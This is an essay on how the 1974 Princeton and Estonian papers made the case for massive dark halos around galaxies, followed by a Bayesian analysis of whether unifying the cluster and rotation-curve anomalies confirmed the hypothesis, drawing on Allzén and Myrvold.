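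For example, a speed of 225 kilometres per second at 10 kiloparsecs (kpc, about 3,260 light years each) from the centre implies a mass of 1.2 × 10¹¹ Suns inside that distance. If the speed is still 225 km/s at 30 kpc, the mass inside is three times as large. If there were no mass beyond 10 kpc, the speed at 30 kpc would be 130 km/s.

Starlight fades quickly towards the edge of a galaxy, so if the total mass keeps growing with radius there, the added mass must be very dim. Einasto modelled the Andromeda galaxy from its rotation and got a mass-to-light ratio above 1,000 near the last measured point. The old stars that astronomers expected to find there have a ratio of about 1.

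The best measurements came from radio telescopes, which detect hydrogen gas beyond the visible stars. In 1972 David Rogstad and Seth Shostak published rotation curves for five galaxies that stayed flat far from the centre. In 1973 Morton Roberts and Arnold Rots reported that the curves of three more, including Andromeda, "decline slowly, if at all". According to *The Rotation Curves of Galaxies*, astronomers had used visible light to trace Andromeda's rotation out to 24 kpc, and radio observations extended this to 30 kpc. Even the larger distance is only about one and a half times the radius of the visible galaxy.

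These results were less secure than they now seem. A radio group in Cambridge found that Andromeda's curve declined, as theory predicted. Radio telescopes also pick up some signal from either side of where they point, which can distort a curve. De Swart notes in the doctoral thesis *How dark matter came to matter* (2022) that only half of the curves Roberts had compiled by 1974 were flat at large distances. Vera Rubin and Kent Ford had measured Andromeda in visible light in 1970, but they considered it a "matter of taste" how to extend the curve past the last measured point.

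Even a flat rotation curve can't be used to measure mass beyond its last point, because in Newtonian gravity a spherical shell of matter exerts no net pull on anything inside it. A halo could extend ten times further without changing the motion of the gas.

### A halo to keep the disc stable

A third argument for halos came from computer simulations rather than observations. Jeremiah Ostriker, a Princeton astrophysicist who had worked on the stability of rotating stars, wondered whether a rotating disc of stars would be stable. He and his colleague James Peebles simulated discs of 150 to 500 points moving under gravity. The discs quickly lost their shape and formed bars.

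Ostriker and Peebles found that a disc survived only if its rotational energy was at most about 0.14 times its gravitational energy. If all the Milky Way's mass is in its disc, the ratio is far higher. They therefore proposed in 1973 that a large part of the mass lies in a roughly spherical halo, which adds gravitational energy without adding rotation.

Specialists were sceptical. Alar Toomre, an authority on the stability of discs, called the problem "a real migraine", and Richard Miller objected that the argument assumed a symmetrical galaxy, which the Milky Way isn't. The argument also required no extra mass, only that part of the mass astronomers had already counted be in a halo within the visible galaxy instead of in the disc.

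However, it gave Ostriker the idea that a halo might also dominate further out. Amos Yahil, a former particle physicist, had heard Ostriker and Peebles present their result. His own work on clusters suggested that their mass had no sharp edge, and he wondered whether the same was true of galaxies. He and Ostriker began to collect estimates of the mass of galaxies within different distances of their centers, and Peebles joined them later.

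### The Princeton paper

Ostriker, Peebles and Yahil published *The Size and Mass of Galaxies, and the Mass of the Universe* in October 1974. In four pages, they compared twelve mass estimates and plotted mass against distance from the galaxy's centre. De Swart traces most of the estimates to their sources, showing what the group took from earlier work and what it calculated itself.

| Method | Distance from the centre | Where the masses came from |
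|---|---|---|
| Rotation of three galaxies | 10 to 30 kpc | Results published in 1973, with some distances changed |
| Pairs of galaxies | Roughly 30 kpc | One published result, one recalculated, one from an unpublished study |
| Dwarf satellites of the Milky Way | Beyond 30 kpc | New calculations from data published in 1966 |
| Andromeda's approach to the Milky Way | About 700 kpc | A 1959 argument with updated speeds |
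| Small groups of galaxies | About 1,000 kpc | A statistical analysis published in 1973 |

The rotation measurements came from Roberts and Rots. The group used values of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.25 × 10¹² solar masses at 10, 20 and 30 kpc, apparently one for each galaxy. These distances don't all match those Roberts and Rots used, and de Swart could not find out why.

Mass estimates from pairs of galaxies conflicted. Thornton Page had calculated a mass of only 0.02 × 10¹² Suns for spiral galaxies, about a tenth of what rotation implied at a similar distance. The group plotted his result without discussing the conflict. Yahil recalled in 2020 that they thought Page was wrong "but we didn't know why". Sidney van den Bergh's figures for pairs in the Virgo cluster seemed too high, so the group dropped some of his data and recalculated the mass as 0.3 × 10¹² Suns. They also used part of an unpublished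 study by Bernard Jones, another Princeton astronomer.

Ostriker and his colleagues estimated the Milky Way's mass from the sizes of its dwarf satellites. A large galaxy pulls harder on the near side of a small companion than on the far side, which strips away the companion's outer stars, so the size of what remains indicates the large galaxy's mass. Paul Hodge's 1966 study had estimated the masses of the dwarfs but not of the Milky Way, so the group did that calculation itself. The calculation gives M/r³, where M is the Milky Way's mass and r is the distance at which the dwarf passes closest to it, so overestimating r by 20 per cent raises the mass by 73 per cent. The group left half of the dwarfs out of its diagram because their distances were too uncertain.

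Andromeda provided what Ostriker later considered the strongest single piece of evidence. Most galaxies are moving away from us as the universe expands, but Andromeda is approaching at about 120 kilometres per second. In 1959 Franz Kahn and Lodewijk Woltjer realised that gravity must have stopped the two galaxies from separating and pulled them back, all within the age of the universe. If the galaxies started together and move along a straight line, their separation r, relative speed v and the time t since the start are

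r = a(1 − cos η)

v = √(GM/a) × sin η / (1 − cos η)

t = √(a³/GM) × (η − sin η)

Here M is their combined mass, 2a is their greatest separation, and η runs from 0 at the start to π when they turn round and 2π when they meet again. With r at 700 kpc, an approach speed of 120 kilometres per second and a time of 10 billion years, the equations give about 5 × 10¹² Suns, more than ten times the conventional mass of the two galaxies. Ostriker (1987), in *Mass Determinations and Dark Matter at Intermediate Scales*, gives the same total for the 1974 data and assigns about 2 × 10¹² Suns of it to the Milky Way. But he had by then found that the answer depends heavily on where the mass is. If it were all at the galaxies' centre of mass, midway between them, the total would be lower by a factor of nine.

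For the largest distances, the team used a 1973 paper by Peebles and his student Margaret Geller, who had applied the virial theorem to a whole catalogue of galaxies in small groups. Using a whole catalogue reduced the risk that a few misidentified members would distort the result. Peebles and Geller found an average mass of about 2 × 10¹² Suns per galaxy and no statistical sign that the groups were flying apart.

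Ostriker, Peebles and Yahil concluded from these estimates that the mass of a giant spiral galaxy grows in proportion to radius from 20 to 500 kpc and reaches about 10¹² Suns. This gave a mass-to-light ratio of about 200, whereas earlier studies of pairs of spirals had found ratios between 1 and 20. Astronomers had therefore underestimated the masses of galaxies by a factor of ten or more. The group suggested that the missing mass was a giant halo of faint stars.

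It is much more certain that mass increases with radius than that it increases in exact proportion. The 2 × 10¹² solar masses that Ostriker assigned to the Milky Way is eight times the rotation estimate at 30 kpc. If that mass lies within 300 kpc, as he later assumed, the radius is ten times larger, so mass is nearly proportional to radius. If it lies within 700 kpc, the radius is 23 times larger, so mass grows much more slowly than radius.

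The group then multiplied its mass-to-light ratio by the light that galaxies emit per unit volume of space. This gave an average density for the universe of 2 × 10⁻³⁰ grams per cubic centimetre, about 20 per cent of the critical density at which gravity would just halt the expansion. A 1971 estimate by Stuart Shapiro, one of Peebles's students, had been only 1 per cent.

### What was new, and what came from rotation curves

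Ostriker wrote in 1987 that the paper "contained no new work". Its observations were not new, except possibly Jones's unpublished study, but some of its calculations were. The group calculated the Milky Way's mass from Hodge's dwarf galaxies, revised van den Bergh's result and updated Kahn and Woltjer's. De Swart goes too far in concluding that neither 1974 paper contained new calculations, since his own account describes several.

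Rotation curves contributed less to the case than their fame suggests. They supplied three of the twelve estimates that de Swart describes, none of them beyond 30 kpc. The largest was 0.25 × 10¹² solar masses, hardly more than the conventional mass of about 0.2 × 10¹² for a large spiral. The flat curves suggested that the enclosed mass was still increasing with radius at the edge of the visible galaxy, but the claim of a tenfold increase depended on the satellites, Andromeda and the groups.

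Ostriker concluded that all the evidence pointed to a mass of about 10¹² Suns for a giant spiral galaxy, but that none of it was very good. He wrote that Andromeda's rotation curve "did not extend very far", that the results from pairs of galaxies were inconsistent and that the sample of dwarf galaxies was small.

### The Estonian paper

Jaan Einasto reached the same conclusion from a different starting point. At Tartu Observatory he modeled galaxies by combining populations of stars, each with its own age, composition and mass-to-light ratio. By 1969 he knew that no combination reproduced the fast rotation at Andromeda's edge. He first supposed that the gas there was not moving in circles, in which case he could not have inferred the mass from its speed, but he later called this the wrong decision.

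Flatter rotation curves made that explanation harder to accept. In 1972 Einasto's younger colleague Enn Saar suggested that galaxies might contain something other than known stars. Einasto thought the corona could hardly consist of stars of any kind, because it was too large and massive. Even if all the other stars in a galaxy had collapsed to a point, they would not have released enough energy to expand the corona to its present size. So he agreed with the Princeton group about how much unseen matter there was, but disagreed about what it was.

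Einasto needed objects further out than the gas to measure the corona. He realised that a smaller companion galaxy would do, since it would move inside the corona if the corona was large enough. Astronomers can measure only the part of the companion's velocity along the line of sight, Δv, and only its apparent separation s from the main galaxy on the sky. For circular orbits seen from random directions, averaging over many pairs gives

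M = 3.4 × (average of Δv² × s) / G

where M is the mass of both galaxies. If Δv is typically 120 kilometres per second at a separation of 100 kpc, for instance, the mass is about 1.1 × 10¹² Suns. Orbits that aren't circular change the factor of 3.4, and the formula fails if the two galaxies aren't in orbit around each other.

Einasto, Saar and a student, Ants Kaasik, used published data on 105 pairs of galaxies from Page and Igor Karachentsev. They sorted the pairs into five groups by separation and plotted mass against radius, much as the Princeton group did. The physicist Yakov Zeldovich urged them to publish in a major journal, and *Dynamic evidence on massive coronas of galaxies* appeared in *Nature* in July 1974. They concluded that a galaxy's corona is about ten times as massive and ten times as large as its known population of stars, and that the density of matter in galaxies is 20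 per cent of the critical density. They also argued that coronas would reduce or even remove the mass discrepancy in clusters, which hot gas could not do because X-ray observations had revealed too little of it.

Einasto recalls in *Dark Matter and Large Scale Structure* that the discrepancy in ellipticals helped him see this connection. Page had found an average mass-to-light ratio of about 66 for elliptical galaxies in pairs, but Einasto's models allowed at most 30 for the stars in ellipticals.

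The Estonians also seem to have made no new observations. De Swart and colleagues write that they combined published data with "their own", but de Swart's later thesis refers to Einasto's earlier studies of rotation, which reanalysed other people's measurements, and concludes that neither group made any observations for its paper. The night sky at Tartu was in any case too bright for significant work of this kind. Einasto's models of stars and the use of the pairs to trace a corona were original, so the paper was a new analysis of old data.

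Einasto found the problem in rotation curves, but he got his masses at large distances from pairs of galaxies. The two papers were written independently, but their evidence overlapped because both used work by Roberts and Page. The Princeton group thought the mass it took from Page's work on pairs was too low, while the Estonians used his data to support massive coronas.

### Why astronomers joined the two problems

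Clusters and rotation curves had mostly been separate subjects, studied by different people. De Swart and colleagues argue that astronomers put the two problems together because the growth of cosmology gave them a reason to, not simply because evidence accumulated until someone noticed what it meant.

Several changes made the average density of the universe important around 1970. Astronomers had hoped to learn the fate of the universe by measuring how fast its expansion was slowing, using distant galaxies as standards of brightness. But Beatrice Tinsley and others showed that galaxies change in brightness as they age, which made them poor standards. Cosmologists could instead determine the universe's fate from its density, but they needed the masses of galaxies to calculate it. Physicists were also moving into astronomy, rising from 26 per cent of American astronomers with doctorates in 1966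 to 45 per cent in 1970.

Many of these cosmologists also hoped that the universe was "closed", meaning that its density was above the critical value and gravity would eventually reverse the expansion. Some found this philosophically attractive, partly because it seemed to fit Ernst Mach's idea that all the matter in the universe determines how strongly objects resist acceleration. Visible galaxies supplied only about a hundredth of the mass required, so believers in a closed universe had a reason to look for more.

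The Princeton paper shows signs of this hope. Its first paragraph states that observations may be consistent with a universe that is "just closed" if galaxies are much more than ten times as massive as people thought. But the group's estimate of the density was five times too low to close the universe. Ostriker told de Swart that people working on cosmology believed they knew what the density should be, and that this belief was part of his group's motivation.

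The case is weaker for the Estonians. They also compared their density with the critical value, but Saar recalled that everyone writing about cosmology had to do so. Einasto's own account begins with a model of Andromeda that didn't work, and he used clusters and pairs of galaxies to test his solution.

The wish for a closed universe can explain why people searched for mass, but not what they found. In December 1974 Richard Gott, James Gunn, David Schramm and Tinsley combined several kinds of evidence and concluded that the density of the universe was only about 6 per cent of the critical value and that the universe was open. The Princeton group gave a simpler reason why specialists had missed the halos. A shell of matter has no effect on motions inside it, so an astronomer studying the inner part of a galaxy could ignore whatever lay further out. Only someone who compared the masses measured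 out to several distances would notice that they kept growing.

*Five decades of missing matter* (de Swart, 2024) quotes a later interview in which Peebles said that each argument might contain some systematic error, so no single one was compelling, but that many arguments pointed the same way.

### Burbidge's objection and the dispute of 1975

Many astronomers disliked the conclusion. The astrophysicist Geoffrey Burbidge drafted a reply within a month of the Princeton paper and published it in 1975. He reviewed both teams' arguments and concluded that there was "no unambiguous dynamical evidence" for very massive halos. He wrote that the increase in mass was real only if each pair or group of galaxies was a genuine physical system held together by gravity. Ambartsumian had questioned the same assumption for clusters in 1958.

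This is a serious objection, because a false assumption could have produced the trend that both groups reported. If many of the pairs are unrelated galaxies that happen to lie near each other on the sky, their speeds differ by random amounts unrelated to their separation. If this difference, Δv, is typically 120 kilometres per second at every separation, the formula for pairs gives 1.1 × 10¹² Suns at 100 kpc and 3.4 × 10¹² at 300 kpc. The calculated mass grows in proportion to separation even though there is no halo.

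The objection applies most strongly to the Estonian paper, whose masses at large distances came from pairs. It also applies to the groups in the Princeton paper, despite Geller and Peebles's statistical precautions. It is much weaker against the rotation curves and the dwarf satellites, and it is hard to apply to Andromeda, whose approach needs some explanation whether or not other pairs are real. But the rotation curves were too short to establish a large halo, and the satellite and Andromeda methods relied on very few objects.

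Jürgen Materne and Gustav Tammann supported Burbidge at a European astronomy meeting in Tbilisi in the summer of 1975, and published their criticisms in 1976. They argued that conventional masses were enough for gravity to hold small groups of galaxies together. They calculated mass-to-light ratios of about 4 for groups dominated by spirals and 30 for groups dominated by ellipticals, far below the Princeton team's 200. Karachentsev, in *Velocity Dispersion in Small Systems of Galaxies*, attributes such reductions to better measurements of speed, attention to smaller systems within the groups, and the removal of galaxies that only appeared to belong to the groups.

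Materne and Tammann also thought that the unusually massive galaxies at the centres of some clusters could account for the clusters' high masses. Their remaining arguments came from cosmology. The amounts of light elements produced in the Big Bang suggested a density of about 5 per cent of the critical value, and the universe seemed to be expanding too smoothly for galaxies to be so heavy. The density figure is a limit on ordinary matter only, so it counts against halos of gas or faint stars but not against every kind of unseen mass.

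The Estonians had already found some evidence that their companions were genuine. *Missing mass around galaxies* (November 1974) reported that elliptical companions and companions containing gas occupied different regions around giant galaxies, with a clear line between them. Galaxies that merely happened to lie in the same direction would not be expected to separate this way, so the pattern suggested that many companions really were near the main galaxy. It didn't prove that they orbited it or show how massive the corona was.

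*Mass-to-Light Ratios of Binary Galaxies* describes a survey that provided better data on pairs. Observers took spectra of 116 galaxies, finishing in the spring of 1975. They considered the published speeds unsuitable for measuring masses because there were too few, nobody knew how earlier observers had chosen the pairs, and the speeds were probably not accurate enough. Both 1974 papers had relied on published speeds of this kind.

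## Whether joining two known anomalies gives new support

The two 1974 papers contained few if any new observations, and many of the older ones they relied on were poor. Even so, astronomers came to see the papers as a turning point in the case for unseen mass. The philosopher Simon Allzén thinks they had good reason, because the papers connected facts that astronomers had studied separately. He first argued this in *Bayesian Unification in the History of Dark Matter* (2025) and revised the argument a month later in *Evidential Reconfiguration as Bayesian Confirmation For Dark Matter* (2026).

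He concentrates on two anomalies, the fast motions of galaxies in clusters and the flat rotation curves of spiral galaxies. Astronomers knew about both before 1974, and the halo hypothesis was partly an attempt to explain them. The anomalies had neither temporal nor use novelty, so on a strict reading of either standard they should not have supported the hypothesis.

Allzén replies that the anomalies acquired a different role as evidence. He calls this evidential reconfiguration, and defines it as a change in what scientists treat as background, what they treat as evidence, and which claims they take to depend on which others. He uses the term structural novelty for a new relation of dependence between facts that people already accept. He argues that from 1974 astronomers could use rotation curves to judge what to expect in clusters, and vice versa, because the halo hypothesis explains both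 by the mass of the halos. He uses a theory of unification by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold to show that this can count as confirmation.

### Facts that become informative about each other

In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, Myrvold says that a hypothesis unifies two facts if each tells us more about the other once we suppose that the hypothesis is true. One of his examples is Mars, which takes 1.88 years to travel round the zodiac and appears to move backwards about every 2.14 years. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, so the second number follows from the first:

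1.88 / (1.88 − 1) = 2.14 years

In a basic Earth-centred system, the backward motion comes from a separate small circle, which could turn at any speed. The two numbers together favour Copernicus, because his system requires them to match, while in the basic Earth-centred system the match is a coincidence. Neither number alone favours either system, because neither system predicts how long Mars should take to go round.

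Ptolemy's actual system included a rule that tied each planet's small circle to the motion of the sun, and with this rule it links the two numbers as well as Copernicus's system does. Myrvold replies that nobody would have expected the rule to hold without first seeing the planets' motions. The system with the rule should therefore have a much lower prior than the system without it, and it ends up less probable than Copernicus's unless we thought Copernicus's was very improbable to begin with.

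The measure that Myrvold uses is mutual information, the logarithm of how much more probable two claims are together than they would be if they were independent:

I(p, q) = log [P(p & q) / (P(p) × P(q))]

I(p, q) is 0 if the claims are independent, positive if each makes the other more probable, and negative if each makes the other less probable. I(p, q|h) is the same quantity with every probability conditional on h. The logarithms are to base 2, so a value of 1 means the two claims are twice as probable together as they would be if they were independent.

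### Splitting the support into parts

Suppose we measure the support that two facts, e₁ and e₂, give h by the logarithm of P(h|e₁ & e₂) / P(h). By Bayes's theorem, this ratio equals P(e₁ & e₂|h) / P(e₁ & e₂). The definition of mutual information lets us rewrite the top and the bottom:

log P(e₁ & e₂|h) = log P(e₁|h) + log P(e₂|h) + I(e₁, e₂|h)

log P(e₁ & e₂) = log P(e₁) + log P(e₂) + I(e₁, e₂)

Subtracting the second line from the first, and using Bayes's theorem again for each fact, gives

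log [P(h|e₁ & e₂) / P(h)] = log [P(h|e₁) / P(h)] + log [P(h|e₂) / P(h)] + I(e₁, e₂|h) − I(e₁, e₂)

The support from both facts together is therefore the sum of the support from each one alone, plus an extra term for unification. This term is the mutual information between the facts given h and the background knowledge, minus their mutual information given the background knowledge alone.

We could instead measure support by the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The same steps, with not-h in the second line, give

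log [P(e₁ & e₂|h) / P(e₁ & e₂|not-h)] = log [P(e₁|h) / P(e₁|not-h)] + log [P(e₂|h) / P(e₂|not-h)] + I(e₁, e₂|h) − I(e₁, e₂|not-h)

The comparison is now with not-h. This matters because the background probabilities average over h and not-h, so they already include some of the dependence that h creates. In *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, Myrvold (2016) names the two extra terms separately and shows that one can be positive while the other is negative.

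Allzén mixes the two formulas. The equation in his 2026 version measures support by the log Bayes factor, but its extra term subtracts the mutual information given the background, so the equation is wrong except in special cases, such as when h has a prior close to 0 and the background is almost the same as not-h. The equation in his 2025 version matches Myrvold's first formula, but he describes its measure of support as the log Bayes factor.

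### Two anomalies and one halo

An example with invented numbers shows how the extra term works. Let h be the hypothesis that the mass of galaxies' halos affects both anomalies and is equally likely to be high or low. If h is true, each anomaly has a probability of 0.9 when the mass is high and 0.1 when it is low, and the anomalies are independent given the mass. If h is false, each anomaly has a probability of 0.5, independently of the other.

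The cluster anomaly alone has a probability given h of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

This is the same as its probability given not-h, so it doesn't favour h. Neither do flat rotation curves alone. But the probability of both given h is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

while given not-h it is 0.5², or 0.25. The Bayes factor is 0.41/0.25 = 1.64, and all of it comes from the extra term. The mutual information is log 1.64, or 0.71, given h and 0 given not-h.

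We can also take the anomalies one at a time. If h is true, learning of the cluster anomaly raises the probability of a high mass from 0.5 to 0.9. This raises the probability of flat rotation curves from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If h is false, that probability stays at 0.5, so the ratio is again 0.82/0.5 = 1.64. Allzén describes the same process with an integral over all possible halo masses.

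| What astronomers find | Probability given h | Probability given not-h | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both anomalies | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.64 |
| Only the cluster anomaly | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Only flat rotation curves | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Neither anomaly | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.64 |

The table shows that finding only one anomaly would have counted against h, and that finding neither would have supported it as much as finding both. This is because h allows for halos of low mass and predicts only that the anomalies will tend to occur together or not at all. Showing that the halos are massive takes a further step. Of the 0.41 probability that h gives to finding both anomalies, 0.405 comes from the high-mass case, so if h is true and both are found, the mass is almost certainly high.

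The example also shows the error in Allzén's equation. If h has a prior of 0.5, the background probability of both anomalies is 0.33, and their mutual information given the background is log (0.33/0.25), or 0.40. The extra term in his equation is therefore 0.71 − 0.40 = 0.31, but the log Bayes factor is 0.71. The value 0.31 is correct for the other measure, because credence in h rises from 0.5 to 0.62, and log (0.62/0.5) is 0.31.

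Allzén assumes that the anomalies were roughly independent given the background knowledge of the time. In the example, they are exactly independent only if h has a prior of 0. With a prior of 0.4, which he suggested as an illustration for cosmologists in 2025, the anomalies have a mutual information of 0.33. The assumption fits people who had never thought of h, but they had no prior for h.

Later in the 2026 version, he avoids this difficulty by comparing two frameworks. In M₀, each anomaly has its own local explanation and the anomalies are independent. In M₁, halo mass governs both. The Bayes factor for M₁ against M₀, which is 1.64 in the example, needs no background average, so the faulty equation doesn't damage his main argument.

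A more serious question is whether the anomalies were independent before 1974. Allzén relies on the historical finding that different people studied them with different methods, and he calls independence an idealisation of that practice. But astronomers can study two facts separately even when one is evidence for the other. Clusters are made of galaxies, so anyone who suspected that galaxies were heavier than they looked had some reason to expect both anomalies. If this suspicion had raised the probability of the pair from 0.25 to 0.30, the Bayes factor would be only 0.41/0.30, or 1.37.

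### General and specific hypotheses

The size of the extra term also depends on how specific h is. Suppose we test only the claim that halos have a high mass. Each anomaly has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, so each supports the claim by a factor of 1.8. Together they support it by a factor of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. This is more support than the general hypothesis has, but none of it comes from unification, because the anomalies are independent once the mass is fixed.

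Myrvold recognises an extreme case of this in Copernicus's published model, which had all its numbers filled in. If such a model is true, each observation is certain, so learning one observation gives us no information about another. Myrvold therefore looks for unification in the general hypothesis, before anyone has used observations to fill in the numbers. He also discusses common-cause hypotheses, which work in the same way. The hypothesis that two effects have some common cause makes them dependent, even though specifying the cause can make them independent.

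The 1974 claim that giant galaxies have about ten times their conventional mass resembles the specific hypothesis more than the general one. In the example, the choice between them makes little difference to the final probability. If the general hypothesis starts at 0.5, its high-mass version starts at 0.25, and they end at 0.62 and 0.61 respectively. Whether we say that the anomalies supported massive halos separately or by being unified depends on which hypothesis we assess.

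So the ordinary calculation already includes any support that unification provides. Myrvold makes this point with a joke in which a preacher urges a Bayesian to raise his credence in unifying hypotheses, but only by exactly as much as he would have anyway.

### What happens when both anomalies are certain

By 1974 astronomers had accepted both anomalies, so suppose that each has a probability of 1. As in Glymour's derivation, each then also has a probability of 1 given h and given not-h, as long as neither h nor not-h has a probability of 0. Both together have a probability of 1 as well, and

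I(e₁, e₂|h) = log [1 / (1 × 1)] = log 1 = 0

The mutual information given not-h and the mutual information given the background are both 0 for the same reason. The terms for the separate anomalies are log 1, which is also 0. Every term in both decompositions is then 0, so the Bayes factor falls from 1.64 to 1. The halo hypothesis still explains both anomalies by the same mass, but on these credences the explanation gives it no support.

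The two facts have no mutual information if either is certain, but the other can still support h. An astronomer who already knew about the clusters and had thought of h would have gained the full factor of 1.64 on learning that rotation curves were flat. Allzén's problem arises because the hypothesis came after both facts were known.

Myrvold knows that his measure behaves this way. He notes that once two facts are part of people's background knowledge, they are no longer informative about each other, even if they have a common origin. In his original paper, he therefore requires a background that leaves out the evidence, even though his readers know it. He asks what probabilities would be reasonable given that smaller background, and says that people who already know the facts can still answer.

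This is close to the solutions that Howson defended, first with counterfactual credences and later with degrees of support. Myrvold doesn't assume that only one probability function is correct, but he does think that some are more reasonable than others. His account shows how much unification contributes once we have probabilities that don't take the evidence for granted, but it doesn't explain why we may use them.

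### What Allzén thinks was new

Allzén conceded in 2025 that ordinary updating gives no support here. He mentioned Howson and Urbach's method of setting the evidence aside but found it somewhat ad hoc. He thought the 1974 unification "sidesteps" the problem, because the anomalies were old but fitting them under one hypothesis was new. He suggested that this gave the data a kind of use novelty, since nobody had constructed the hypothesis specifically to unify them.

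In the 2026 version, Allzén replaces that suggestion with a distinction between the content of an accepted fact and its role as evidence. Scientists can accept a fact for decades without treating it as evidence for a given hypothesis. They already knew about the two anomalies in 1974, so he thinks it is a mistake to represent the change in their role as if someone had just learned of them. He considers methods that simulate ignorance "neither useful nor historically accurate here".

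In his view, scientists did acquire a claim he labels S, which has two parts. The first is that the anomalies have positive mutual information given the halo hypothesis, and the second is that they are independent once the mass of the halos is fixed. He says the additional support comes from accepting and using S, and he measures that support by the Bayes factor for M₁ against M₀. He doesn't present this as a general solution to the old-evidence problem.

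The distinction between knowing a fact and treating it as evidence fits the history well, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities below 1. For someone certain of both anomalies, the Bayes factor for M₁ against M₀ is 1. S is also false on that person's credences, since the mutual information given h is 0. S can be true only on probabilities that leave the anomalies uncertain, such as the 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in the example. Allzén therefore needs to use one of the earlier solutions to specify what those probabilities represent.

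He could treat them as degrees of support. This would suit him, because we can ask how probable a model makes a known fact without pretending not to know it. But he would then have to find the probabilities, which is especially hard for M₀. He describes M₀ as the situation before 1974, when nobody had articulated a theory of both anomalies. That describes how astronomers worked, which does not determine how probable flat rotation curves were.

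He could also treat S as something that astronomers learned, as Garber treated the discovery that a theory entails a known fact. Suppose an astronomer sets both anomalies aside and has a credence of 0.5 in h. The astronomer hasn't worked out whether h links the anomalies as S says or leaves them independent, with a probability of 0.5 each, and thinks the two equally likely. The probability of both anomalies given h is then

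0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.33

Taking the anomalies into account gives

P(h|both anomalies) = 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.25) = 0.57

The astronomer is now certain of both anomalies. On learning S, the astronomer's credence in h rises again, to

0.41 / (0.41 + 0.25) = 0.62

This last step involves no new observation and doesn't require pretending not to know the evidence, so it represents what Allzén says happened in 1974. Like discovering an entailment, learning S raises the credence only by showing that the known facts were better evidence than they had seemed. However, the starting probabilities, which set the anomalies aside, still need a defence, as they do with Sprenger's theorem.

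### When the new connection is genuine

Anyone can propose that two facts depend on some shared quantity, so Allzén considers how such a proposal could fail. One anomaly might be such weak evidence about halo mass that it barely changes the probability of the other. If each anomaly had a probability of 0.6 with a high mass and 0.4 with a low one, the pair would have a probability of 0.26 given h, and the Bayes factor would be only 1.04.

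The halo hypothesis might also be too loose to link the two anomalies. This was a real concern in 1974, because much of the mass needed in clusters would have to lie farther out than the rotation curves extended. If there is an even chance that the inner and outer parts of halos vary independently, the probability of both anomalies given h falls from 0.41 to 0.33, and the Bayes factor falls to 1.32. Allzén's remaining possibility is that a rival hypothesis links the anomalies just as well.

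He also uses background assumptions to explain why cosmologists accepted unseen mass more readily than astronomers did. In the 2025 version, he attributes the difference to their priors, suggesting 0.4 for a cosmologist and 0.15 for an astronomer. A Bayes factor of 1.64 raises these to 0.52 and 0.22. Both scientists respond correctly to the same evidence, but only the cosmologist ends up thinking that halos are more likely than not.

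The 2026 version adds that such assumptions can affect which connections scientists take seriously. Allzén considers an assumption legitimate if it is independently motivated within an established type of model, has helped to combine separate phenomena into a framework with empirical support, and remains open to revision. He thinks the preference for a closed universe met these conditions, but it is doubtful that it met the second. Relativistic cosmology had helped to combine phenomena in this way, but it allowed for open universes as well as closed ones, so its success was no reason to prefer a closed one.

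### Common origins and coincidences

Marc Lange (2004) and Jonah Schupbach (2005) both pointed out that a hypothesis can make facts informative about each other without giving them a common origin, and vice versa. Lange thought the common origin was what mattered. According to Myrvold, Lange compared Einstein's hypothesis that light consists of quanta with the hypothesis that light has no quanta but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it did. Both hypotheses link the observed phenomena equally well, but Einstein thought the phenomena supported his own more.

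Myrvold replies with an example. You receive two reports of ten coin tosses, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. The reports may describe the same ten tosses of one fair coin, ten tosses each of two fair coins, or ten tosses each of two fair coins that happened to match on every toss.

The reports have a probability of 1/2¹⁰ if there was one coin, 1/2²⁰ if there were two, and 1/2¹⁰ if there were two that happened to match. The evidence therefore supports both the single coin and the coincidence over the plain two-coin hypothesis by a factor of 1,024. But the coincidence had only 1/1,024 of the prior probability of the plain two-coin hypothesis, so it is now only as probable as that hypothesis. If one coin and two coins were equally probable beforehand, the probability of one coin is now above 0.999.

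Myrvold thinks Lange's example works in the same way. The coincidence hypothesis about light gains as much support from the evidence as Einstein's does, but it remains improbable because it started out so improbable. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid write in *Unification and Surprise* that Schupbach also defended Myrvold on this point. Myrvold and Schupbach both argue that the result looks wrong only to someone who already assumes that unification must explain the facts to confirm a theory.

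Lange's medical example raises the opposite difficulty. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard 2018) develops it with a patient who has pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs, and a rash across the face. The patient might have lupus, which can cause both symptoms, or might have flu, which causes the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, which causes the rash. Lupus seems the better explanation because it accounts for both symptoms. But if we suppose the patient has lupus, learning of one symptom doesn't change the probability of the other, so the extra term is no larger for lupus than for the two separate diseases.

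Myrvold answers that if both explanations make the symptoms equally probable, the choice depends on how common the diseases are. Suppose each of the three affects one person in 1,000, independently of the others. Lupus is then 1,000 times as common as the combination of the other two. If lupus affected only one person in ten million, the combination would be ten times as common as lupus, and it would be a mistake to prefer lupus just because it is a single cause.

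Blanchard accepts Myrvold's decomposition but thinks this use of priors deserves more attention. A hypothesis whose parts make one another probable has a higher prior than one that joins unrelated explanations, which he thinks is often why a unified explanation is more credible. Myrvold is wary of any general preference for common origins. Ptolemy could see that a moving Earth would explain the connection between the planets and the sun, but thought he had strong evidence that the Earth did not move.

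The high-mass halo in the earlier example resembles lupus because the two anomalies are independent given that hypothesis. If making one assumption instead of two gives it an advantage over separate explanations, that advantage belongs in its prior and remains even when the anomalies are certain. But someone who thought of halos only because of the anomalies would still need to judge that prior without relying on the anomalies.

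### The surprise of finding a unified theory

Castellani and colleagues argue that Myrvold's view of what can count as evidence is too narrow, because he considers only facts that the theory is about, such as the motions of planets. They also count the discovery that a unified theory of those facts can be constructed at all. Many pairs of phenomena have no unified scientific explanation, so finding one can be surprising. They trace the idea to Whewell, who was impressed that Newton's law of gravitation explained several planetary laws that had seemed unconnected.

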